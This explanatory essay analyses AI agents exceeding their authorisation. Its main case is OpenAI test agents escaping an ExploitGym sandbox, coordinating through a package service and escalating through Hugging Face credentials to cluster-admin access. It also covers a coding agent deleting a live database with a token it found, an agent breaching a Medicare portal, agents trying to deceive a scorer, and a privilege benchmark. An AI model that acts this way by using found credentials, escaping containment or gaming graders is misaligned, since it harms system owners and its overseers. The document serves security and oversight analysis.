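In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they were looking for material that would help them pass. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents left their test environment through flaws in a service that supplied their software packages. They exceeded their task on their own, since nobody told them to attack Hugging Face and no outsider misled them.

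The intrusion is unusually well documented. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In August, OpenAI published its own technical report, and METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation it had conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the attack.

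### A credential that many workloads shared

OpenAI's test containers were not supposed to contact the internet directly. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally, and many of them used the same credential for it. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't get, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. OpenAI says the agents didn't need a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential already let them write there.

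The agents were also using other people's credentials by then. On 13 May, an agent looking for the same protein file tried a publicly exposed Hugging Face user token. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a Hugging Face repository and run a relay to the internet there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this relay to the July attack. Still, the protein task had nothing to do with hacking, so agents were using credentials they had found even outside cyber evaluations.

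On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a flaw in how the package service renewed tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the package service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

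Agents reached the internet again the next day. They also started a new message board, which needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. METR explains that the package service didn't separate users' activity, so one agent could see traces left by another. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, permission to install a package also gave agents the authority to send messages. Giving each workload its own narrow credential might not have stopped the June escalation, because the flaw turned an ordinary reader's credential into an administrator's. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it also blocked the faulty token requests. To stop the messages, each workload would have needed its own package service, or at least its own package store.

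The package service later exposed OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the service used to sign its tokens and used it to create an administrator token. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the stolen key material in a part of the service that anyone could read without logging in, and used it to regain administrator access. On the same day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says these actions didn't contribute to the Hugging Face compromise.

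### From 14 user tokens to several clusters

On 10 July, an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens on the message board. Write access let agents upload datasets. Hugging Face's workers, the programs that process datasets for display, would then open them.

Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return some of its own files, including its environment variables. The agent didn't run any code to do this. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), a security vendor's article that quotes Hugging Face's timeline at length, says the environment contained cloud keys and a fixed password for an internal database. Agents used the password that evening to read the database. Hugging Face found no sign that they changed it or copied it in bulk.

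In the afternoon, a second flaw in dataset processing let agents run commands inside a worker. Their code could then request the temporary credentials for the machine's role from the metadata service. An agent could use these credentials to identify itself to the Kubernetes cluster as the machine.

The machine's identity was useful mainly because it led to service-account tokens, the credentials that Kubernetes gives to programs in a cluster. According to Delinea, the agent had the cluster issue new tokens for a storage driver, valid for 24 hours. The driver's role allowed it to start containers anywhere in the cluster, and no policy blocked containers with full access to the underlying machine. The agent obtained administrator rights on the machine and could read the secrets stored in the cluster.

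One of these secrets was an object containing 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote that the rest of the attack "descends from" this object. The object included a key for the company's virtual private network (VPN), which agents used to enrol machines 181 times. The VPN gave the agents a route to internal systems they couldn't contact from outside.

The agents also got the credential for an access broker, an internal service that connects its users to clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential across many clusters and given it full administrator rights. An agent used it to gain administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

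Another stolen key gave access to every code repository that one of Hugging Face's apps could reach. The agents used the VPN to get past the network restrictions around those repositories. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private repositories and changed one. They also opened a draft pull request to start its pipeline, but the change was never merged or deployed.

In all, agents ran code on 41 workers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

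### Where the chain could have been cut

Each link had a fairly ordinary weakness. Hugging Face has adopted some of the controls below, while others follow from how the credential worked.

| Credential | Weakness | Control that would have cut the link |
|---|---|---|
| Package-service credential | Many workloads shared it, and a flaw could turn it into an administrator's credential | Blocking the faulty token requests, and a separate package store for each workload |
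| 14 user tokens | They were still valid after somebody had published them | Scanning public datasets for tokens and revoking any found |
| Secrets in the worker's environment | A program that opened strangers' files could read them | Removing them from that program, and using short-lived credentials for the database |
| The machine's role | Containers could reach the machine's metadata service | Blocking that access |
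| Service-account tokens | The machine's identity could obtain tokens for a more powerful program | A narrower role for the storage driver, and a ban on containers with access to the machine |
| Object with 136 keys | One permission gave access to all of them | Separate secrets, each readable only by the program that needs it |
| VPN key | It could enrol many machines, including outside ones | A key limited to one use or to known machines |
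| Access-broker credential | Clusters shared it, and it had full administrator rights | A separate credential with a narrow role for each cluster |
| Repository app's key | It gave access to many repositories | Limiting the app to the repositories it needs, and keeping its key outside the cluster |

Blocking one step might not have stopped the attack. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, presents a security company's findings from files the agents left in two public repositories. The files showed three independent routes to administrator rights on a machine. Blocking the metadata service would have closed one way of getting the machine's credentials, but the files suggest that the agents had other ways to take control of it.

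Revoking the 14 tokens might only have delayed the attack, since the agents needed an account that could upload a dataset and might have found another. But creating a new account may not have been easy. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of the public evidence, reports that agents tried to build programs to solve the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups.

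Expiry also does little against a fast attacker. The files contained a temporary cloud credential valid for about six hours, long enough to cover much of the escalation. A database credential in the same files had no expiry date. Both were in publicly readable repositories, so an outsider could have copied them while they still worked.

Narrowing the access broker's credential looks like the most valuable single change. It would have limited the spread between clusters even if an agent already controlled a machine. Its benefit also does not depend on where the agents found the credential, which is uncertain. Delinea places it in the object with 136 keys, whereas OpenAI describes an agent reading a connector secret with a worker's service-account token. If the credential was stored separately, splitting up the 136 keys would not have protected it.

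### When the machine's credentials were refused

Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran code on a worker and got the machine's temporary credentials. The cluster accepted them as the machine's identity and let the agent read information about that machine and its container. It denied the agent's attempts to list resources more widely and read the cluster's secrets.

The refusal shows that a stolen credential doesn't necessarily give access to everything around it. The credential was valid and the agent was running on a production machine, but someone had limited what a machine's identity could read. That limit worked without the cluster having to recognise the caller as an intruder.

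But the machine's identity could reach more than this refusal suggests. In the main attack, an agent with the same kind of credential got the cluster to issue tokens for the storage driver, whose broader role could get the secrets. In the reach calculation from the previous section, the secrets were absent from the first set of permissions and appeared a round or two later. OpenAI doesn't say whether the GPT-5.6 agent tried this route, or whether it would have worked from that worker.

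Similarly, a control protected the metadata service on only one of two routes. An agent first tried to make a worker fetch the service's address, and a list of permitted addresses blocked every attempt, as designed. Once agents could run code in a worker, the list no longer protected the service.

Delinea lists further limits that held, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline:

- The machine's role refused every attempt to change cloud resources. The agents had marked the destructive requests as trial runs, so they would have changed nothing, but the refusals show that the role lacked the permissions.
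- Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys.
- The production database behind Hugging Face's main website stayed out of reach because it accepted connections only through a private link and from approved addresses.

The database is the clearest defensive success, because even the right password would not have worked from the wrong network. The published accounts describe no other route to it. OpenAI reports that agents collected production database credentials on 12 July but doesn't say which database they were for.

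These limits worked even though nobody noticed the attack in time. Hugging Face's systems combined the warning signs correctly but did not rate the alert as serious enough to call the staff on duty.

### Where the accounts differ

The most important disagreement about credentials is over how much administrator access the agents had. Hugging Face wrote that one stolen credential was "cluster-admin everywhere", and Delinea adds that the agent reached most of the clusters that accepted it. In the summary of its report, OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a powerful container in another. Later in the report, OpenAI says that an agent used the broker's credential to list about 54 clusters, but describes the resulting access as read-only. Further on, it refers to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters.

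Hugging Face is describing what the credential allowed, and OpenAI is partly describing what it could confirm that agents did, which may explain some of the difference. An agent that only lists a cluster's contents may still hold a credential that could delete them. Hugging Face's broader description is the better guide to its permissions, while OpenAI's narrower one is more useful for judging the damage.

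The accounts also give different numbers of affected machines. OpenAI says that agents gained administrator rights on at least one production machine, while Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a second-hand summary of Hugging Face's timeline, gives 11. The two figures are compatible, so OpenAI may have confirmed fewer machines.

Accounts differ on how agents used the stolen signing key, which let them make valid identity tokens for Hugging Face's services. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI says an agent used one to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a security benchmark related to the evaluation. If OpenAI is right, the key gave access to another user's data in practice as well as in principle.

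Both companies agree that the agents took little from Hugging Face's customers. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmarks. The agents' credentials could have given them access to much more data.

The figure of under 13 hours also depends on when the attack started. OpenAI puts the first confirmed command in a worker at 16:07 on 11 July. Delinea reports that a command read a worker's service-account token at 10:10 that morning. If that time is correct and in the same time zone, the agents took about six hours longer, but still less than a day in total.

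The companies and METR disagree about the agents' motive. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI also says they were looking for solutions. METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret values that counted as answers. They wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had got those values, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

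METR's explanation has better evidence. Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not their reasoning, while METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. Swarm traces also reports that agents searched Hugging Face's internal chat for information about their evaluation. This fits METR's account, but the agents could also have been looking for solutions. However, METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report.

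METR's investigation doesn't settle the disagreements about credentials, because checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside its scope. The detailed account of what each credential let the agents reach still comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. An early match between the two companies' accounts does support the connection between them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own investigation.

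### Ordinary failures or something new

Some security specialists see little in the case that is specific to AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a major operational failure. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared service with network access, although engineers have known for decades that they should assume a test environment will fail and limit the consequences. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* similarly argues that each step of the attack used a technique security testers already knew well in 2015.

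The credential chain supports this reading. Fixed passwords in environment variables, containers that can reach the machine's role and a shared administrator credential are all familiar weaknesses, and a human attacker could have used them in the same order. The argument is weaker for the start of the attack, when the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and ways to misuse Hugging Face's dataset processing. Akamai describes the first step as exploiting a permitted network path, which makes it sound easier than it was.

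OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls it a major warning shot, though she stresses that this is her personal view. Hugging Face concludes more narrowly, in its timeline quoted by Willison (2026), that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

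The intrusion's speed alone is not strong evidence of something new. UNC6426's escalation took less than three days, with no reported use of AI agents after the initial malware, although SC Media's article says a human team would normally spread such work over weeks or months. The Hugging Face intrusion was faster, at under 13 hours, but the two attacks had different starting points and targets, so comparing them doesn't fairly measure how much time the agents saved.

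Persistence is a more convincing difference. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). By Delinea's count, only 271 belonged to the phases in which agents moved through internal systems. The agents could keep trying paths that a person might have abandoned. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

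The agents also shared what they found. The 14 user tokens became available to every agent on the board, and another agent posted Hugging Face's production credentials there within half an hour of obtaining them. One GPT-5.6 agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A reviewer who had calculated each agent's reach separately would have missed this access. If agents can exchange messages, the calculation has to start with every credential that any of them can get.

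Sharing also makes it harder to tell why some agents escalated. OpenAI says that messages from other agents caused some to depart from their goals. For an agent that joined late, those messages worked somewhat like a prompt injection, although they came from agents in the same evaluation and no outsider misled the group.

Horatau is right about what defenders should fix, because narrower permissions would have limited a human attacker and a group of agents alike. But the case makes those fixes more urgent. A company could once hope that nobody would bother to connect several minor weaknesses in systems run by different teams, but these agents did so with no human directing the individual steps.

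The intrusion is much weaker evidence about how often agents in everyday use would do the same. OpenAI ran the evaluation without its usual safeguards and with a research model trained to be highly persistent. In later tests, the company found that its production instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. That result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI. Those safeguards also don't protect a company from an attacker whose model runs without them.

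### What the companies changed

Hugging Face initially responded by closing the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the affected credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes.

Hugging Face's later changes, as Delinea reports them, address the credential chain. The company blocked containers from reaching the metadata service and gave the remaining workloads their own identities. It shut down the access broker to rebuild it, and is adding checks for tokens used from unexpected places. It also replaced all its infrastructure's credentials, including those on clusters the agents never entered, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch as a precaution. Much of that work was necessary because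 of shared, long-lived credentials, since a company that can't tell where a stolen key worked has to replace keys everywhere.

OpenAI concentrated on containment and monitoring. It shut down the research model and locked away its stored copies. It also removed the package service from the research containers and required virtual machines for all their workloads, with outbound network access denied at first. It is adding separate layers of network control that a compromised workload can't change. Another system now checks models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, and the most serious alerts call staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

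That claim is plausible, but an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff received a warning, traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. The new rule on pausing addresses that mistake. OpenAI wrote much less about credentials in its published plan. It called least privilege vital but didn't explain how it would divide or limit the permissions that let agents read 956 of its secrets.

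## Having access and being authorised to use it

Many of the credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion worked as designed, although nobody had meant the agents to use them. A credential gives its holder access, meaning a service will carry out certain requests. Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to give it, and it covers only the uses that person meant to allow. A developer usually knows why each key exists and can keep within its purpose, but an agent has only its instructions and what it can read, which may not show what a key is for.

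Authorisation may depend on more than one person. The developer who sets a task decides what the agent should do, but a key in the project folder may belong to a colleague. The developer can't authorise the agent to use that key in ways the colleague wouldn't allow. If nobody has stated a rule, a practical test is whether both people would have agreed to the use if the agent had asked first.

### A key in an unrelated file

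In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Crane said the agent had found the necessary token in an unrelated file, according to *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026). *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

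The agent made two separate mistakes. It assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which an agent with full authorisation could also have done. It also used a token that nobody had given it for this task. If the deletion had removed only test data, Crane might have been pleased with the result, but he still wouldn't have authorised it. The token's presence on the machine showed only that somebody had needed it for something. Asking Crane would have taken a few minutes, and the agent had no way to undo the deletion.

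An agent can reasonably use a key without asking if the key is in the project's own test settings and the task is to make the tests pass, because somebody put it there for running tests. Where a key is stored is therefore evidence of what its owner meant to allow, though an agent can misread that evidence.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed and had violated every principle it was given. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation.

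Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was long-lived and covered everything in the customer's account. Crane had complained that such tokens have blanket permissions. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have protected the live database. Railway later recovered the data.

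### Shared credentials and open sessions

OpenAI's shared credential for the package service let agents leave one another notes, which the company hadn't foreseen. An unforeseen use can still be authorised. For example, OpenAI might not have minded if an agent had stored a file there to reuse later in its own task. Asking agents on other tasks for a missing file is different. OpenAI ran those agents in separate containers, so an agent could have inferred that it wasn't supposed to contact them.

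OpenAI believes the agents wrote the notes because they generalised from their training, which teaches models to work together through an official collaboration tool. Asking for help was correct in that tool but unauthorised on the package service.

An administrator session left open is an even harder case, because the agent may use it without ever choosing a credential. Suppose a developer logs in to the company's cloud account as an administrator for some maintenance, then asks an agent to fix a failing test. The test needs a storage folder that doesn't exist. The agent creates the folder with the cloud provider's command-line tool, which uses the saved login automatically. The developer may have left the session open for this purpose or forgotten about it, and the session looks the same to the agent either way.

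Most developers would accept a small step such as creating an empty folder, but not a change to who can read the company's storage, even if the same session allows both. An agent that can't tell why a session is open can still consider how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

Sometimes an agent can tell that it is exceeding its authorisation. During training, OpenAI told an agent to set the update time of a post on a test social media site to a particular value, but the agent's interface had no way to do this. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used them to give itself the same rights, then changed the time. The browser had been given those rights by accident, and a request to edit a post doesn't imply permission to take over the machine.

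An AWS outage in December 2025 led to a dispute over who is to blame for a failure when an agent works with an engineer's access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused the 13-hour interruption. Amazon rejects this and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

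These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why anyone chose to delete the system. Amazon is right that a person or another tool could have done the same damage with that role. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes Amazon's claim that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but the public statements don't settle whether the engineer approved the deletion. The case is good evidence that an agent's access can be wider than its owner realises, but we can't infer much from it about how Kiro behaves.

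### Counting every readable credential as granted

In all these cases, the person responsible would have done better to assume that the agent might use whatever it could. The argument for this has three premises: people leave many limits unstated when they set tasks, persistent agents look for other means when something blocks them, and services check whether a credential is valid but not why it is being used. If all three are true, nothing reliably prevents an agent from using a credential it can read, so anyone planning an agent's access should count every readable credential as granted.

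"Granted" here is a planning assumption and doesn't make the use acceptable. A company can assume that staff might read an unlocked file and still forbid them to read it. If "granted" meant "authorised", the PocketOS agent would have done nothing wrong in using the token.

The first premise is plainly true of short requests such as "Fix the failing test". People can write the limits down, which helps with dangers they foresee, but nobody can list every key on a machine and every way to misuse it. The agent may also ignore the written limits, as the PocketOS agent apparently did.

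A capable agent may infer an obvious limit that nobody has stated, just as a plumber who finds a customer's car keys knows not to drive the car. But the inference depends on facts the agent may not have. For example, Abdelwahab points out that Railway's interface may treat production and staging alike, even though a person knows the difference.

OpenAI illustrates the second premise with an example from 8 May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online files, but it had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After working at it for a long time, the agent tried to break through the package service to get the files, but failed. OpenAI also found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. When probing helped an agent finish its task, the agent earned a reward, which can reinforce the habit.

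An internal OpenAI agent showed the same persistence on an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the portal's server, and read parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a company statement that its models "took actions we did not intend".

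The Medicare case supports the premise about persistence but not the conclusion about credentials. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent hadn't needed a private account or password, so removing every key from its environment wouldn't have stopped it. Limiting the websites it could contact might have stopped it.

These examples show that some agents sometimes behave this way, which is enough for the argument here, but they don't show how often. They come from training and testing, and the Medicare agent ran without a public model's usual safeguards. OpenAI searched billions of runs for such incidents and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That suggests a low rate per run, but one organisation may have had several incidents and the search may have missed some. OpenAI's chief strategy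 officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't reported it.

Railway's account supports the third premise. Its interface handled the agent's deletion as it would have handled one from a build pipeline, because the token was valid. The objection is that a service can check more than the token. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to cancel, and Railway has since extended this delay to requests from programs. The service still can't determine why a deletion was requested, but someone who knows the reason has time to cancel it. The delay wouldn't help if an agent used the token to copy private data, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

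The premises therefore support the conclusion as a rule for planning, except where a service adds its own checks. An owner can follow this rule without removing every credential. For example, a key that can only read made-up test data may be safe to leave where the agent can find it, even if the agent is certain to use it.

### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models for a closely related habit, using a more powerful tool when a narrower one would do. They wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, including coding, databases and healthcare. In each one, an agent received a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three had narrow permissions and three had excessive ones, such as administrator rights or access to more data than necessary. The agent had up to five turns,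 and the researchers counted a failure if it used a more powerful tool while it still had a narrow one left to try.

In one scenario, a user asked an agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent first tried the normal enrolment tool and got a message that the service was briefly unavailable, with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, the agent used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

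The overall rates below follow from the paper's results for each type of risk. The last two columns show the risk of the agent using administrator-level tools and the risk of it affecting more users or systems than the task requires.

| Model | All scenarios (%) | Administrator-level tools (%) | Wider effects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 84 | 37 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56 | 73 | 28 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 52 | 24 |
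| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37 | 50 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33 | 42 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32 | 37 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22 | 27 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Just under 10 | 14 | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The models differ enough to matter when a company chooses one. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3.5-397B is very large and still failed in a third of the scenarios. Several models did especially badly on infrastructure tasks, where DeepSeek-v3.2 failed 46 per cent of the time.

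Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 more after trying two. A test that measured only the first choice would have missed about nine-tenths of the model's failures.

The simulation exaggerates this pressure. Every narrow tool returned an error the first time the agent called it and worked the second time, while the powerful tools always worked immediately. An agent that tried two narrow tools once each saw both fail and might reasonably have suspected a wider fault, although retrying either would have worked. Real tools fail less regularly, and powerful ones fail too, so these percentages aren't estimates of what happens in everyday work.

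The study also gave the agents every tool openly. An agent that chose an administrator's tool used more power than it needed, but it didn't take a credential nobody had offered. Agents may be more reluctant to take such a credential, or a blocked agent may treat a key it finds as just another tool. The study can't distinguish these possibilities.

### What prompts and training change

Yang and colleagues also tried telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools, but the effect weakened once the narrow tools started failing.

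General safety training didn't reliably help. The researchers tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but while one model's rate of choosing overly powerful tools fell slightly, from 69 to 63 per cent, the other's rose from 50 to 61 per cent. This is unsurprising, because enrolling a student is a harmless request and the training did not address which tool to use.

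Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models 1,994 examples of careful tool use, then let them practise on other tasks. The models earned the highest reward for finishing with narrow tools and were penalised for moving to broader ones too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent. After training, the rate was 40 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 19 per cent for a version of it trained to reason at length. The models kept at least 95 per cent of their scores on general tests.

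The practice tasks didn't overlap with the test scenarios, but in both, the narrow tools failed on the first call and worked on the second. The models may have partly learned that a second attempt always works. A fairer test would vary how often the tools fail. Even in the best of these results, the agent chose an overly powerful tool in almost one scenario in five.

OpenAI found a much larger improvement, a more than 100-fold reduction, after the Hugging Face intrusion. The test measured how often a model running with ChatGPT's instructions and software tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate could drop to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. The baseline used the simpler instructions that OpenAI gives to research models in evaluations.

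OpenAI's report gives a relative reduction without the baseline or the number of runs, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour still happens. If the baseline was 50 per cent, the remaining rate could be almost 0.5 per cent, and at least one of 1,200 agents acting independently would almost certainly try it. If the baseline was 1 per cent, the remaining rate would be at most 0.01 per cent, and the chance that any of the 1,200 tried it would be at most about 11 per cent. The phrase "can drop" also suggests a favourable result rather than an average. A test built around hacking tasks may not predict what an agent does when it repairs a database.

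The result is still encouraging because it suggests that instructions and software can greatly change behaviour without retraining the model. But OpenAI changed both at once, so the figure doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Yang and colleagues' weaker results came from instructions alone, on different models and tasks, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

OpenAI also offers a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before the agent can take them. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face intrusion, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. This might have stopped many of the runs early. However, the reviewer judged actions that had already happened, and an agent that met a refusal might have tried something else.

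### Whether good behaviour can replace limits

Better model behaviour can supplement external limits but can't replace them. None of the models in the tool study chose correctly every time, and most did worse after errors. This matters because an agent has the most reason to try a credential it has found when it is blocked. A company that changes models may get very different behaviour with the same credentials, and attackers choose their own models.

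An external limit works whatever the agent decides. If the token on the PocketOS machine had worked only in staging, the agent couldn't have used it to damage the live database. How often an agent misuses its access still matters, because one that does so once in a thousand tasks does far less damage than one that does so every day.

Limits on access also can't prevent every unauthorised action. An agent whose job is to delete old test databases needs permission to delete test databases, and that permission also covers any that a colleague is still using. Unless somebody has marked such a database as protected, its safety depends on whether the agent checks before deleting it.

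## Limiting permissions to the task

An agent that deletes old test databases may delete the wrong one, but its permissions determine whether a mistake can affect anything else. Least privilege means limiting those permissions to what the task needs, which is hard to know in advance because the agent works out its steps as it goes. When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, nobody knows yet whether the fix will require changing one file, installing a newer package or connecting to a database.

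If the owner grants every permission a repair might need, most will go unused, but the agent could still misuse them by mistake or by following a stranger's instruction. With only the permissions that every repair needs, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more. To reduce both problems, the owner can set an outer limit before the work starts, such as one repository and its test data. A program outside the model then grants permissions within that limit as the steps require them, and withdraws them afterwards.

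*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that permissions should be checked at each tool call. The model proposes a call, and a separate program allows or refuses it. That program can record which rule it applied, whereas a model's own choice leaves no such record.

### Five levels of limits

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an owner can apply least privilege. Suppose the failing test is in a company's billing project:

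- Which tools the agent can see. The agent gets tools to read and edit files, run the tests and propose a change. It doesn't get the tools for deleting repositories or deploying software, so a misleading comment can't lead it to call them.
- Whether the current step needs the call. The agent can see the tool for proposing a change, but a check refuses the call until the tests have passed.
- Which arguments the call may have. The agent may edit the project's source files but not its pipeline settings, and may propose changes only to this repository.
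- What data comes back. The test's output may include environment variables, so a filter removes the database password before the model receives the text.
- What passes to a sub-agent, meaning another agent that the first one starts for part of the work. A sub-agent that looks up the error message gets permission to read the documentation, but not to edit the code.

The weak point in this example is the test command. The agent can edit the test, so permission to run it is permission to run almost any code. A check on the tool's name and arguments won't show what that code does, so the owner also needs a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses the code can reach. A sandbox can block a destructive command, but it can't check whether an email that the agent sends is part of the task.

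The same trade-off affects where any check should run. A check close to the model can take account of the task and the earlier steps, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A check at the database or code host is much harder to bypass, but it can usually use only the credential and the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several layers.

Permissions also need to end when the task does. Relying on a token's expiry time works poorly, because the token may stay valid for hours after the task is finished, or expire halfway through and force the agent to request access again.

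### Whose identity the agent uses

A service limits each request based on the identity used to make it. An agent can use the identity of the person who gave it the task, its own identity, or its own identity with a record that it is acting for that person.

| Identity | What limits the agent | Whom the service's records name |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The user's permissions, unless the token is narrower | The user |
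| The agent's own | The agent's permissions, whoever gave it the task | The agent |
| The agent's own, on the user's behalf | What both the agent and the user may do, if the service checks both | The agent and the user |

Running an agent under the developer's identity is the easiest arrangement because the access already exists. But if the agent deletes a database, the deletion appears in the logs under the developer's name, and an investigator may not be able to tell which of them did it. The owner also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking the developer's, unless the agent has a separate token.

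An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than any of its users, and its owner can suspend it without affecting them. A separate identity suits a scheduled job that nobody in particular requested. But if many people share the agent, someone with few permissions can get it to do things they couldn't do themselves, as with the shared GitHub apps described earlier.

The third arrangement avoids both problems and is usually the best choice for an agent that takes requests from people. OAuth, the standard family of protocols for delegated access, has an extension that lets a service exchange a user's token for one that an agent can use on the user's behalf. Surapani and colleagues warn that the user's identity can still get lost. An agent may pass work to a sub-agent whose credential identifies only the running program. The database at the end of the chain can then identify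 the program that called it, but not the user who made the request or what that user had allowed.

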